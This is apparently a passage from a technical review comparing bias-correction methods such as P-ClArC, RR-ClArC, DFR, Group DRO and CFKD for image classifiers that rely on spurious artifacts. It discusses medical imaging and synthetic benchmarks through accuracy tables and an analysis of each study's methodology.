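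### Clean accuracy as evidence of a new strategy

Dreyer and colleagues write that clean accuracy could in principle rise if the network finds strategies based on other features. With RR-ClArC, clean accuracy fell in ten of the twelve settings, by up to 5.5 points, and stayed the same in the other two. With P-ClArC, it rose in four settings, by at most 0.3 points. These small rises are not a sign of learning, because an edit can't teach the network anything.

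In one additional experiment, however, VGG-16 became much more accurate on clean X-rays when Dreyer and colleagues penalised the gradient of the log-probabilities instead of the class scores. They call this a favourable regularisation, and the change could simply have reduced overfitting. The same penalty failed to remove the timestamp bias on ImageNet.

Clean accuracy did not rise, but this is only weak evidence that the networks did not adopt a new strategy. They had trained on many images without the artifact, so their clean accuracy may have had little room to improve. A network could also replace one strategy with another that is equally accurate.

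### The 2025 medical study

Pahde and colleagues repeated the comparison on medical images in a study in *Machine Learning*. They used VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them with attention. The datasets were ISIC (skin lesions), HyperKvasir (endoscopy images) and CheXpert (chest X-rays).

The study covers both real and inserted artifacts. The real ones include band-aids and rulers beside skin lesions, insertion tubes in endoscopy pictures and pacemakers in chest X-rays. Pahde and colleagues used these to test methods for finding and locating artifacts. To test corrections, they inserted artifacts into one class of each dataset:

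- a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's field of view, in 20% of the melanomas
- a timestamp in 10% of the endoscopy pictures that show disease
- extra brightness in 10% of the chest X-rays that show an enlarged heart

The uncorrected networks relied heavily on these artifacts. When every skin image had a black circle, VGG16 classified 88% of the non-melanoma lesions as melanoma, compared with 4% without the circle.

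The table again gives accuracy in percent, first clean and then biased. R-ClArC is the version of the edit that applies only to selected images. Pahde and colleagues did not use RRR on the chest X-rays, because brightness has no location to mask.

| Images and network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | R-ClArC | RR-ClArC | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, VGG16 | 85 / 25 | 42 / 58 | 84 / 59 | 82 / 64 | 82 / 73 |
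| Skin, ResNet50 | 87 / 28 | 82 / 59 | 87 / 60 | 86 / 76 | 84 / 51 |
| Skin, transformer | 81 / 27 | 81 / 30 | 81 / 30 | 81 / 31 | 77 / 59 |
| Endoscopy, VGG16 | 97 / 67 | 78 / 88 | 97 / 89 | 96 / 95 | 97 / 96 |
| Endoscopy, ResNet50 | 97 / 62 | 83 / 92 | 97 / 92 | 97 / 96 | 97 / 82 |
| Endoscopy, transformer | 93 / 42 | 93 / 43 | 93 / 42 | 93 / 42 | 92 / 54 |
| Chest, VGG16 | 83 / 53 | 77 / 78 | 83 / 78 | 83 / 82 | – |
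| Chest, ResNet50 | 81 / 44 | 72 / 76 | 81 / 76 | 82 / 79 | – |
| Chest, transformer | 80 / 25 | 80 / 32 | 80 / 32 | 80 / 31 | – |

With the two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, RR-ClArC beat both edits on biased images every time. R-ClArC, which required no training, still achieved between two thirds and nine tenths of RR-ClArC's gain on those images, with almost no loss on clean images.

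Plain P-ClArC raised biased accuracy nearly as much as R-ClArC but often damaged clean accuracy. ResNet50's clean accuracy on endoscopy pictures fell from 97% to 83%, which is hard to reconcile with the main text's claim that all the corrections kept clean accuracy high. The appendix acknowledges a drastic loss with VGG16 and attributes it to collateral damage, but it singles out the chest X-rays, although the loss on skin images was far larger.

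Pahde and colleagues list as a limitation that corrections, especially edits without training, "might not sufficiently foster valid behavior, but only unlearn invalid strategies". They attribute P-ClArC's poor accuracy on biased skin images with VGG16 to the same problem, since an edit does not let the network learn an alternative.

This describes the method correctly, but it probably isn't the main reason for the poor result. VGG16 correctly classified 85% of the skin images without a circle before the edit and 42% after it. These images had no artifact whose influence the network needed to replace, so the edit must have disrupted a strategy that already worked. The same disruption probably affected the biased images.

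Neither P-ClArC nor RR-ClArC helped the transformer much. RR-ClArC reduced the average slope along the concept direction to 0.00 in all three datasets, but biased accuracy rose by no more than six points. The transformer must also have detected the artifacts through other directions.

Elsewhere in the study, Pahde and colleagues computed the transformer's concept directions at its last layer. If they also applied the corrections there, only one linear layer remained after it. In that case, a strong penalty and an edit would remove the same component of the weights, which would explain why their results were so similar. RRR did better, raising accuracy on biased skin images from 27% to 59%, perhaps because it does not require frozen early layers.

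Pahde and colleagues also tested the methods on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They added static noise to half the recordings of one heart condition. The uncorrected network then wrongly diagnosed the condition in 43% of noisy recordings from patients without it. RR-ClArC reduced this figure to 9% and P-ClArC to 2%, with no loss of accuracy on clean recordings. Overall accuracy on noisy recordings changed less, rising from 94% to 96% with either method.

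### Who ran the comparisons

The researchers who developed RR-ClArC ran both comparisons. Frederik Pahde was joint first author of the 2024 paper, and Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin worked on both. They had an interest in the success of their new method and tuned it themselves. But Samek and Lapuschkin had also helped develop P-ClArC, so they knew the edit well and were unlikely to have implemented it badly. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* later described RR-ClArC as the state of the art among corrections of this type.

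*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) provides some support and favours neither method. It also reports experiments on networks trained on images with inserted patterns. P-ClArC narrowed the gap between images with and without the pattern, but reduced clean accuracy to what the paper calls "unacceptable levels". The paper proposes a rival correction, which gives its authors a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of existing ones.

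### What a gain on biased images can show

A biased test set is a good way to check whether a network still responds to an artifact. After VGG-16 was corrected with RR-ClArC on the ISIC images, its accuracy was 74.3% without the hidden message and 57.0% with it. The message hardly alters the visible picture, so the difference means that the network still responded to it. The average slope along the concept direction had fallen from 3.68 to 0.12, in Dreyer and colleagues' units, which by itself would suggest that the network had almost stopped using the message.

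For an inserted artifact, it is useful to ask how much of the lost accuracy a correction recovers. Let $C$ be the uncorrected network's accuracy on clean images, $B$ its accuracy on biased images, and $B'$ the accuracy on biased images after the correction. The recovered share is

$$R = \frac{B' - B}{C - B}$$

For VGG-16 on Bone Age, $R$ is $27.6/29.0$, or 95%, with P-ClArC and 96% with RR-ClArC. An $R$ of 100% means that the network classifies images with the artifact as accurately as it previously classified images without it. The network can reach 100% by ignoring the artifact and otherwise keeping its old strategy, so a gain up to that level does not require a better strategy.

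With RR-ClArC, $R$ was between 54% and 97% for every convolutional network and inserted artifact in the two studies' image tests. For the electrocardiograms, $R$ was 100% when calculated from the rounded accuracies. These results can therefore be explained without assuming that the network learned a new way to classify images. A value well above 100% would be much stronger evidence of such learning, because the network would then do better with the artifact than it originally did without it.

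The edit also serves as a control, because any gain from P-ClArC comes without further training. If RR-ClArC gains more, the difference may come partly from new weights on valid features, but it may also come from a better threshold, from tuning $\lambda$, or from avoiding the damage that a fixed edit causes.

A network can have high biased accuracy and still respond to the artifact. After correction with RR-ClArC, ResNet-18 scored 74.2% on brightened X-rays and 71.1% on clean ones, so brightness evidently still affected some answers, though it now corrected more than it made wrong. Equal accuracies would not prove that the network ignores the artifact either, since the artifact could correct some answers and make the same number of others wrong.

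### Measurements that could detect a better strategy

Testing each image with and without the artifact avoids this last problem, because it shows how often the classifier's answer changes. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) does this for classifiers that detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The spurious feature is the view from which the X-ray was taken, and a generator makes a copy of each image as seen from a different view.

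The paper reports how often the prediction changes, along with the AUC on the original images and on the copies. The AUC complements the first measure because a network that gives every image the same answer never changes its prediction, but its AUC shows that it can't tell the classes apart. As the bias in the training data grew stronger, the AUC on the copies fell towards chance, while the AUC on the originals declined more slowly.

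The AUC on biased images would help here too, because it can distinguish a better classifier from a better threshold, as it did in the earlier example with three numbers. If RR-ClArC raised this AUC more than the edit did, the threshold could not be the only reason for its advantage.

The TCAV score is less useful for this comparison. Moving the original activation along $v$ doesn't change the activation that P-ClArC passes to the head, so the edited network's slope along $v$ should be exactly zero. But Dreyer and colleagues report slopes above zero for P-ClArC, including one that rose from 5.39 to 13.79 for EfficientNet-B0 on the skin images. They probably measured the slope of the head alone, after the edit, which describes how the head would respond to changes that the edit keeps from reaching it.

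Comparing individual mistakes would be more informative. For each image with an inserted artifact, one can compare the corrected network's prediction with the original network's prediction on the clean copy. If the two networks make mostly the same mistakes, the correction has probably restored the old strategy. If the corrected network gets different images right, its strategy has changed, though not necessarily for the better.

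To find out whether the new strategy is better, researchers would have to change the valid features directly, as Chew and Wang did by swapping halves of images. For skin lesions, they could replace the lesion and leave the surrounding skin and the artifact unchanged. A network that relies more on lesions after the correction should respond more strongly to the replacement than it did before, and its predictions should match the new lesion's diagnosis.

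A further control would separate the effect of the penalty from that of training. Researchers could insert P-ClArC and then fine-tune the head for ten ordinary passes, whereas Dreyer and colleagues fine-tuned it before the edit. If this matched RR-ClArC, the penalty's advantage would come from letting the head adapt, and a developer could get the same result without tuning $\lambda$.

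## A comparison with near-perfect correlations and few counterexamples

Delzer and Bender came close to running this control in their April 2026 reproducibility study. They fine-tuned each network after inserting P-ClArC, so the layers above the edit could adapt to it. They compared the result with RR-ClArC, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), Group DRO and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), applying all five methods to the same biased networks. The bias was also much stronger than in the earlier comparisons.

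### Five datasets in nine versions

| Dataset | Classes | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Celebrity smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| Blond | Celebrity blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Healthy tissue or cancer metastases | Colour cast of the hospital |
| Follicles | Primordial or growing follicle | Size of the follicle |

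The Follicles dataset contains microscope images of rat ovaries. A growing follicle has extra granulosa cells inside its outer ring, which is the valid feature, but it is also usually larger than a primordial follicle.

Delzer and Bender made a symmetric and an asymmetric version of each dataset except Follicles. Each version has 800 training images:

| Version | Class A, feature absent | Class A, feature present | Class B, feature absent | Class B, feature present |
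|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 392 | 8 | 8 | 392 |
| Asymmetric | 200 | 200 | 392 | 8 |

The 200 validation images have the same proportions, so each small group has only two images. Follicles kept its natural proportions, with at least 93 training images in every group.

In the symmetric versions, the spurious feature alone is enough to classify 784 of the 800 training images correctly. In the tests by Dreyer and colleagues and by Pahde and colleagues, only 8% to 50% of the images in one class had the inserted artifact, so the networks needed valid features to classify the rest.

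The symmetric versions also lack a neutral anchor value, because the two classes mostly have opposite values along the concept direction. The direction is harder to estimate too, because a comparison within one class is between eight images and 392.

The asymmetric versions are more like the case of an artifact in one class. A classifier that predicted class A whenever the feature was present, and class B otherwise, would get 592 of the 800 training images (74%) right. To do better, a network has to separate the 200 class A images without the feature from the class B images. This probably explains why the uncorrected networks started from a higher average group accuracy in these versions, for example 68.1% on asymmetric Squares compared with 51.1% on symmetric Squares.

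The starting networks were ResNet-18s that Delzer and Bender trained from random weights. In seven of the nine versions, the network classified every training image correctly, including the few counterexamples. On symmetric Squares, it still ignored the valid feature almost entirely and classified only 1.8% of the worst group correctly in the test.

### Results with correct group labels

The table gives average group accuracy in percent, then worst-group accuracy. All methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

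| Dataset version | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
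| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
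| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine versions and the second highest in two. RR-ClArC beat P-ClArC on this measure in eight versions. In five of those eight, the gap was 3.2 points or less, including symmetric Squares (79.6% and 78.6%). The widest gap was on asymmetric Smiling, where RR-ClArC reached 80.5% and P-ClArC 65.6%. The two methods differed more in worst-group accuracy, where RR-ClArC led in seven versions by 5 to 51 points.

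These gaps do not measure the difference between editing alone and training, because P-ClArC was also fine-tuned. On Squares, the projection worked best directly after the first convolutional layer, so fine-tuning could still change nearly the whole network. Delzer and Bender report no results for P-ClArC without fine-tuning.

They say RR-ClArC does better because it changes how the network behaves, while P-ClArC only changes the activations. But P-ClArC also changed the weights in this comparison, which weakens this explanation. The two methods differ here mainly in how they suppress the concept direction, since P-ClArC uses a fixed block and RR-ClArC uses a penalty. RR-ClArC also had more settings to tune and trained for longer, sometimes for over 200 passes through the data, compared with at most 25 for P-ClArC.

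The narrow gaps suggest that much of RR-ClArC's advantage in the earlier comparisons came from letting the head adapt, while the wide ones suggest that the penalty sometimes helps further. Each version was run only once, so the evidence for both conclusions is weak.

In Delzer and Bender's plots for Squares, the ideal decision boundary is a vertical line, which depends only on the square. Both methods moved the boundary towards this line without losing accuracy on the large groups. RR-ClArC's boundary was smoother and, on asymmetric Squares, nearly followed the ideal line.

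If the large groups in symmetric Squares stayed at about 100% accuracy, the two accuracies in the table imply that P-ClArC's small groups were at about 37% and 77%, and RR-ClArC's at about 54% and 65%. On that assumption, the methods classified a similar share of the counterexamples correctly overall, but P-ClArC's accuracy differed more between the two small groups. A badly placed anchor value could cause such an imbalance, although fine-tuning could have corrected it.

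On symmetric Squares, Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than P-ClArC but much lower average accuracy. It improved accuracy on the small groups at the expense of the large ones, and its decision boundary was irregular.

On asymmetric Camelyon17, the order reversed. P-ClArC reached 81.5%, while RR-ClArC scored 75.1%, slightly below the uncorrected network. CFKD also failed there, lowering worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender found nothing obviously wrong with its counterfactuals, but judging such images requires a pathologist. Only P-ClArC and Group DRO raised the average in all nine versions.

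### Two ways of retraining the same last layer

The comparison between DFR and CFKD on symmetric Squares is the most informative result for the dispute about editing. DFR reached 52.1% and CFKD 94.5%, although Delzer and Bender retrained only the last layer in both cases. That layer is linear and can use only the activations it receives from the frozen layers. Those activations must therefore have contained the square's brightness in a form that a linear layer could read, even though the original network hardly used it.

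DFR lacked a training signal because the network had already memorised all 32 images in its balanced set, eight from each group. CFKD generated four counterfactuals for each training and validation image and added those in which only the background had changed.

Delzer and Bender also suggest that DFR failed because simple features such as brightness may be easier to separate in earlier layers, which DFR cannot access. CFKD's result on symmetric Squares counts against this explanation, since CFKD used the same last layer.

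Memorised images can't explain all of DFR's weak results. The starting network for symmetric Smiling had an average group accuracy of only 55.0% on its training images, so the balanced set should have produced large gradients. DFR still raised the test average only from 51.3% to 57.5%, while CFKD reached 79.6%. Eight images per group were probably too few to represent the variety of faces. DFR did much better on Follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the network had not memorised them all.

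Swapping the image generator gives further evidence that the added images made the difference. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* reports CFKD's results on symmetric Squares with four generators. With ACE and DiME, accuracy stayed at its starting value of 51.1%. FastDiME raised it to 88.1%, and SCE, the generator used in the 2026 study, raised it to 94.5%.

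CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data, so CFKD benefited indirectly from counterexamples that DFR and the other methods did not receive. For Squares, the network is a reasonable substitute for a human expert, since anyone can see whether the square is dark or bright.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* reports that, in a test with a weaker correlation, a human teacher also improved the network, though less than the artificial teacher did. A teacher that answered at random reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

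The inference also depends on only the last layer having been retrained. The 2025 paper gives the same 94.5% for CFKD, but says only that the classifier is retrained, without limiting this to the last layer. If the earlier layers also changed in that run, they could have learned the valid feature during the correction.

If the inference holds, an edit alone would probably achieve little on symmetric Squares, because the old head gave the valid feature almost no weight.

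### Choosing settings with two images per group

Delzer and Bender chose among the corrected networks by average group accuracy on the validation images for every method except CFKD. For CFKD, they chose the number of passes by feedback accuracy, which needs no group labels, and otherwise stayed close to the published settings. P-ClArC had 13 possible layers, two classes from which to compute the concept direction, two kinds of direction and three ways of summarising the activations, which gave 156 combinations.

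With 156 combinations to compare, chance plays a large part. In a symmetric version, the two small validation groups contain four images in total. A network that classifies half of such images correctly has a one in sixteen chance of getting all four right. If all 156 combinations produced networks of this quality, and their errors were independent, about ten would get all four right. In practice the errors are not independent, but a worse network can still easily outscore a better one by chance.

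Selecting settings on validation images affected the comparison between P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. On Follicles, the P-ClArC network with the best validation accuracy scored 76.6% in the test. Its concept direction was the weight vector of a linear classifier. Using a signal direction instead, with nothing else changed, would have given 81.1%, higher than RR-ClArC's 79.8%. On asymmetric Blond, projecting after layer 1 gave the best validation result, but projecting after layer 6 gave the best test result.

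RR-ClArC is more exposed to this problem because the search must also cover its penalty settings. Delzer and Bender found that small changes in these settings could alter the result drastically, and that settings that worked well on one version of a dataset did not work well on the other. DFR and Group DRO had few settings to tune, which made a lucky choice less likely.

### Group labels found by SpRAy

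In practice, developers rarely have group labels. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the corrections with labels from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by how the network appears to classify them. It has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap $h_i$ for each image, which shows how much each part of the image, or each unit in a hidden layer, contributed to the class score.
2. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is, for example with $s_{ij} = \exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, and keep only the links between close neighbours.
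3. Collect these similarities in a matrix $S$, and compute the eigenvectors of $I - D^{-1}S$ with the smallest eigenvalues, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of $S$. They give each image a short list of coordinates, and images with similar heatmaps end up close together.
4. Find clusters among these points, and have a person decide which clusters reflect the spurious feature.

Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size. Delzer and Bender instead plotted the points in two dimensions and outlined the clusters by hand. They knew which feature to look for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could find the same clusters.

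Even so, four of the nine versions yielded no usable labels: both versions of Blond, the asymmetric version of Smiling and the symmetric version of Camelyon17. In Blond, the clusters often followed the colour of the background rather than gender. In symmetric Camelyon17, a black bar across a few images stood out more than the colour cast. The background colour and the black bar may both be spurious features that nobody intended to include.

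The table gives average group accuracy for the other five versions, with true labels and with SpRAy's.

| Dataset version | P-ClArC, true labels | P-ClArC, SpRAy | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 78.6% | 76.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 85.2% | 76.2% | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 65.9% | 64.6% | 68.7% | 57.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.5% | 76.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
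| Follicles | 76.6% | 78.3% | 79.8% | 68.8% |

P-ClArC now beats RR-ClArC in three of the five. It also led on Camelyon17 with true labels, so the order changed only on Smiling and Follicles. RR-ClArC lost about 11 points on each, and on Follicles it fell below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to the group of unsmiling faces with an opaque watermark, but only six belonged there. The other 24 had a more transparent watermark, like most unsmiling faces. A network that still relied on the watermark would classify those 24 correctly and so appear to do well on this small group. Such wrong group labels in the validation set therefore favour networks that remain biased.

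The evidence fits this explanation. Among the 20 RR-ClArC networks with the highest validation accuracy on Smiling, one did about as well on the test images as the best network with true labels. So the concept direction was good enough despite the label errors, and the validation images led to the wrong choice of network. On Follicles, where the labels of one group were only 63% correct, validation accuracy had no meaningful relation to test accuracy.

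Squares gives an idea of how much the results vary by chance. SpRAy mislabelled only three of the 1,000 symmetric images, yet RR-ClArC's accuracy rose from 79.6% with true labels to 86.8% with SpRAy's. That 7.2-point difference is at least as large as the gap between RR-ClArC and P-ClArC in seven of the nine versions with true labels. P-ClArC's accuracy fell by nine points on asymmetric Squares, although nearly all of SpRAy's labels were right there too.

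CFKD needs no group labels, so its results stayed the same. On this measure, it has a clear practical advantage if a competent teacher is available.

### One starting network and a shared author

Delzer and Bender trained one starting network for each dataset version and report no standard errors. The same design trained from different random weights might have memorised other details and responded differently to each correction. They describe their results as "indicative of practical trends rather than as absolute performance rankings".

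The study is independent of the researchers who developed P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, so it is a useful check on the comparisons by Dreyer and colleagues. However, Bender helped develop CFKD, the method that ranked first. The design also suits CFKD, whose main strength is creating counterexamples, because the datasets have hardly any. DFR had to reuse the training images, which Delzer and Bender concede probably made it less effective, and Group DRO started from networks that had already memorised their counterexamples.

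The study's new evidence comes from the asymmetric versions. It is not a replication of the earlier results for CFKD, because nearly all its figures for the symmetric versions and Follicles had already appeared in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, an October 2025 paper that both authors also worked on. CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC have identical averages in both papers. RR-ClArC differs only on Squares, where it tied with P-ClArC at 78.6% in 2025. The figures for DFR differ on four of the five datasets, by up to 9.4 points.

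The 2025 paper also varied the strength of the correlation and the amount of data. RR-ClArC and DFR deteriorated sharply as the correlation grew stronger. Both did badly with few images and improved quickly with more, though they remained below CFKD. The low scores in the table are therefore partly due to a shortage of images.

At the other extreme, where the training data had no correlation between class and spurious feature, CFKD and RR-ClArC still improved the networks. Some of their gain must therefore come from something other than removing the targeted bias. For CFKD, the authors suggest that the teacher passes on knowledge about other spurious features.

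A stronger starting network may narrow the differences. UNI is a model pretrained on tissue images. On symmetric Camelyon17, a linear classifier on top of UNI scored 70.6% without correction, compared with 55.3% for ResNet-18. DFR raised UNI's score to 73.6%, and CFKD raised it to 75.2%. The 2025 paper did not test P-ClArC or RR-ClArC with UNI.

### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Independent tests that include both P-ClArC and RR-ClArC are still rare. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares more than a dozen ways to reduce bias, including DFR and Group DRO, but no method based on concept directions. In most of its tests, DFR and Group DRO had worst-group accuracies within four percentage points of those from ordinary training. Ordinary training already reached 64% or more in the worst group, so there was much less bias to correct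 than in Squares.

The comparison in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* bears more directly on whether the head needs to adapt. In two test settings, P-ClArC had accuracies of 16.9% and 8.3% on clean images, while A-ClArC, which fine-tunes the head, had 76.8% and 75.7%. P-ClArC had a narrower gap between clean and biased images, but this means little when its accuracy is so low. These results do not include RR-ClArC.

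*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) introduces an edit that needs neither group labels nor retraining. The edit raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on the celebrity photographs. The paper compares these results with the 92.9% and 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for DFR. The gap is large, but DFR used balanced, labelled images. The Waterbirds figures also come from different networks, while both networks were ResNet-50s on the celebrity photographs, which makes that comparison somewhat fairer.

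The most recent evidence on large pretrained models is *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (October 2026). It uses UrbanCars, where the background and a second object are both spurious cues, and compares methods only with others that classify in the same way. This separates the benefit of an edit from the benefit of a newly trained head.

When CLIP classified the cars by matching images to text prompts, it scored 50.0% overall and 0% in the worst group. Of the four earlier debiasing methods tested with the same text matching, three left the worst group below 7%, and the fourth, FairerCLIP, raised it to 58.1%. Broad pretraining therefore does not guarantee that a correction will work without a new head, at least when two spurious features point to the same class.
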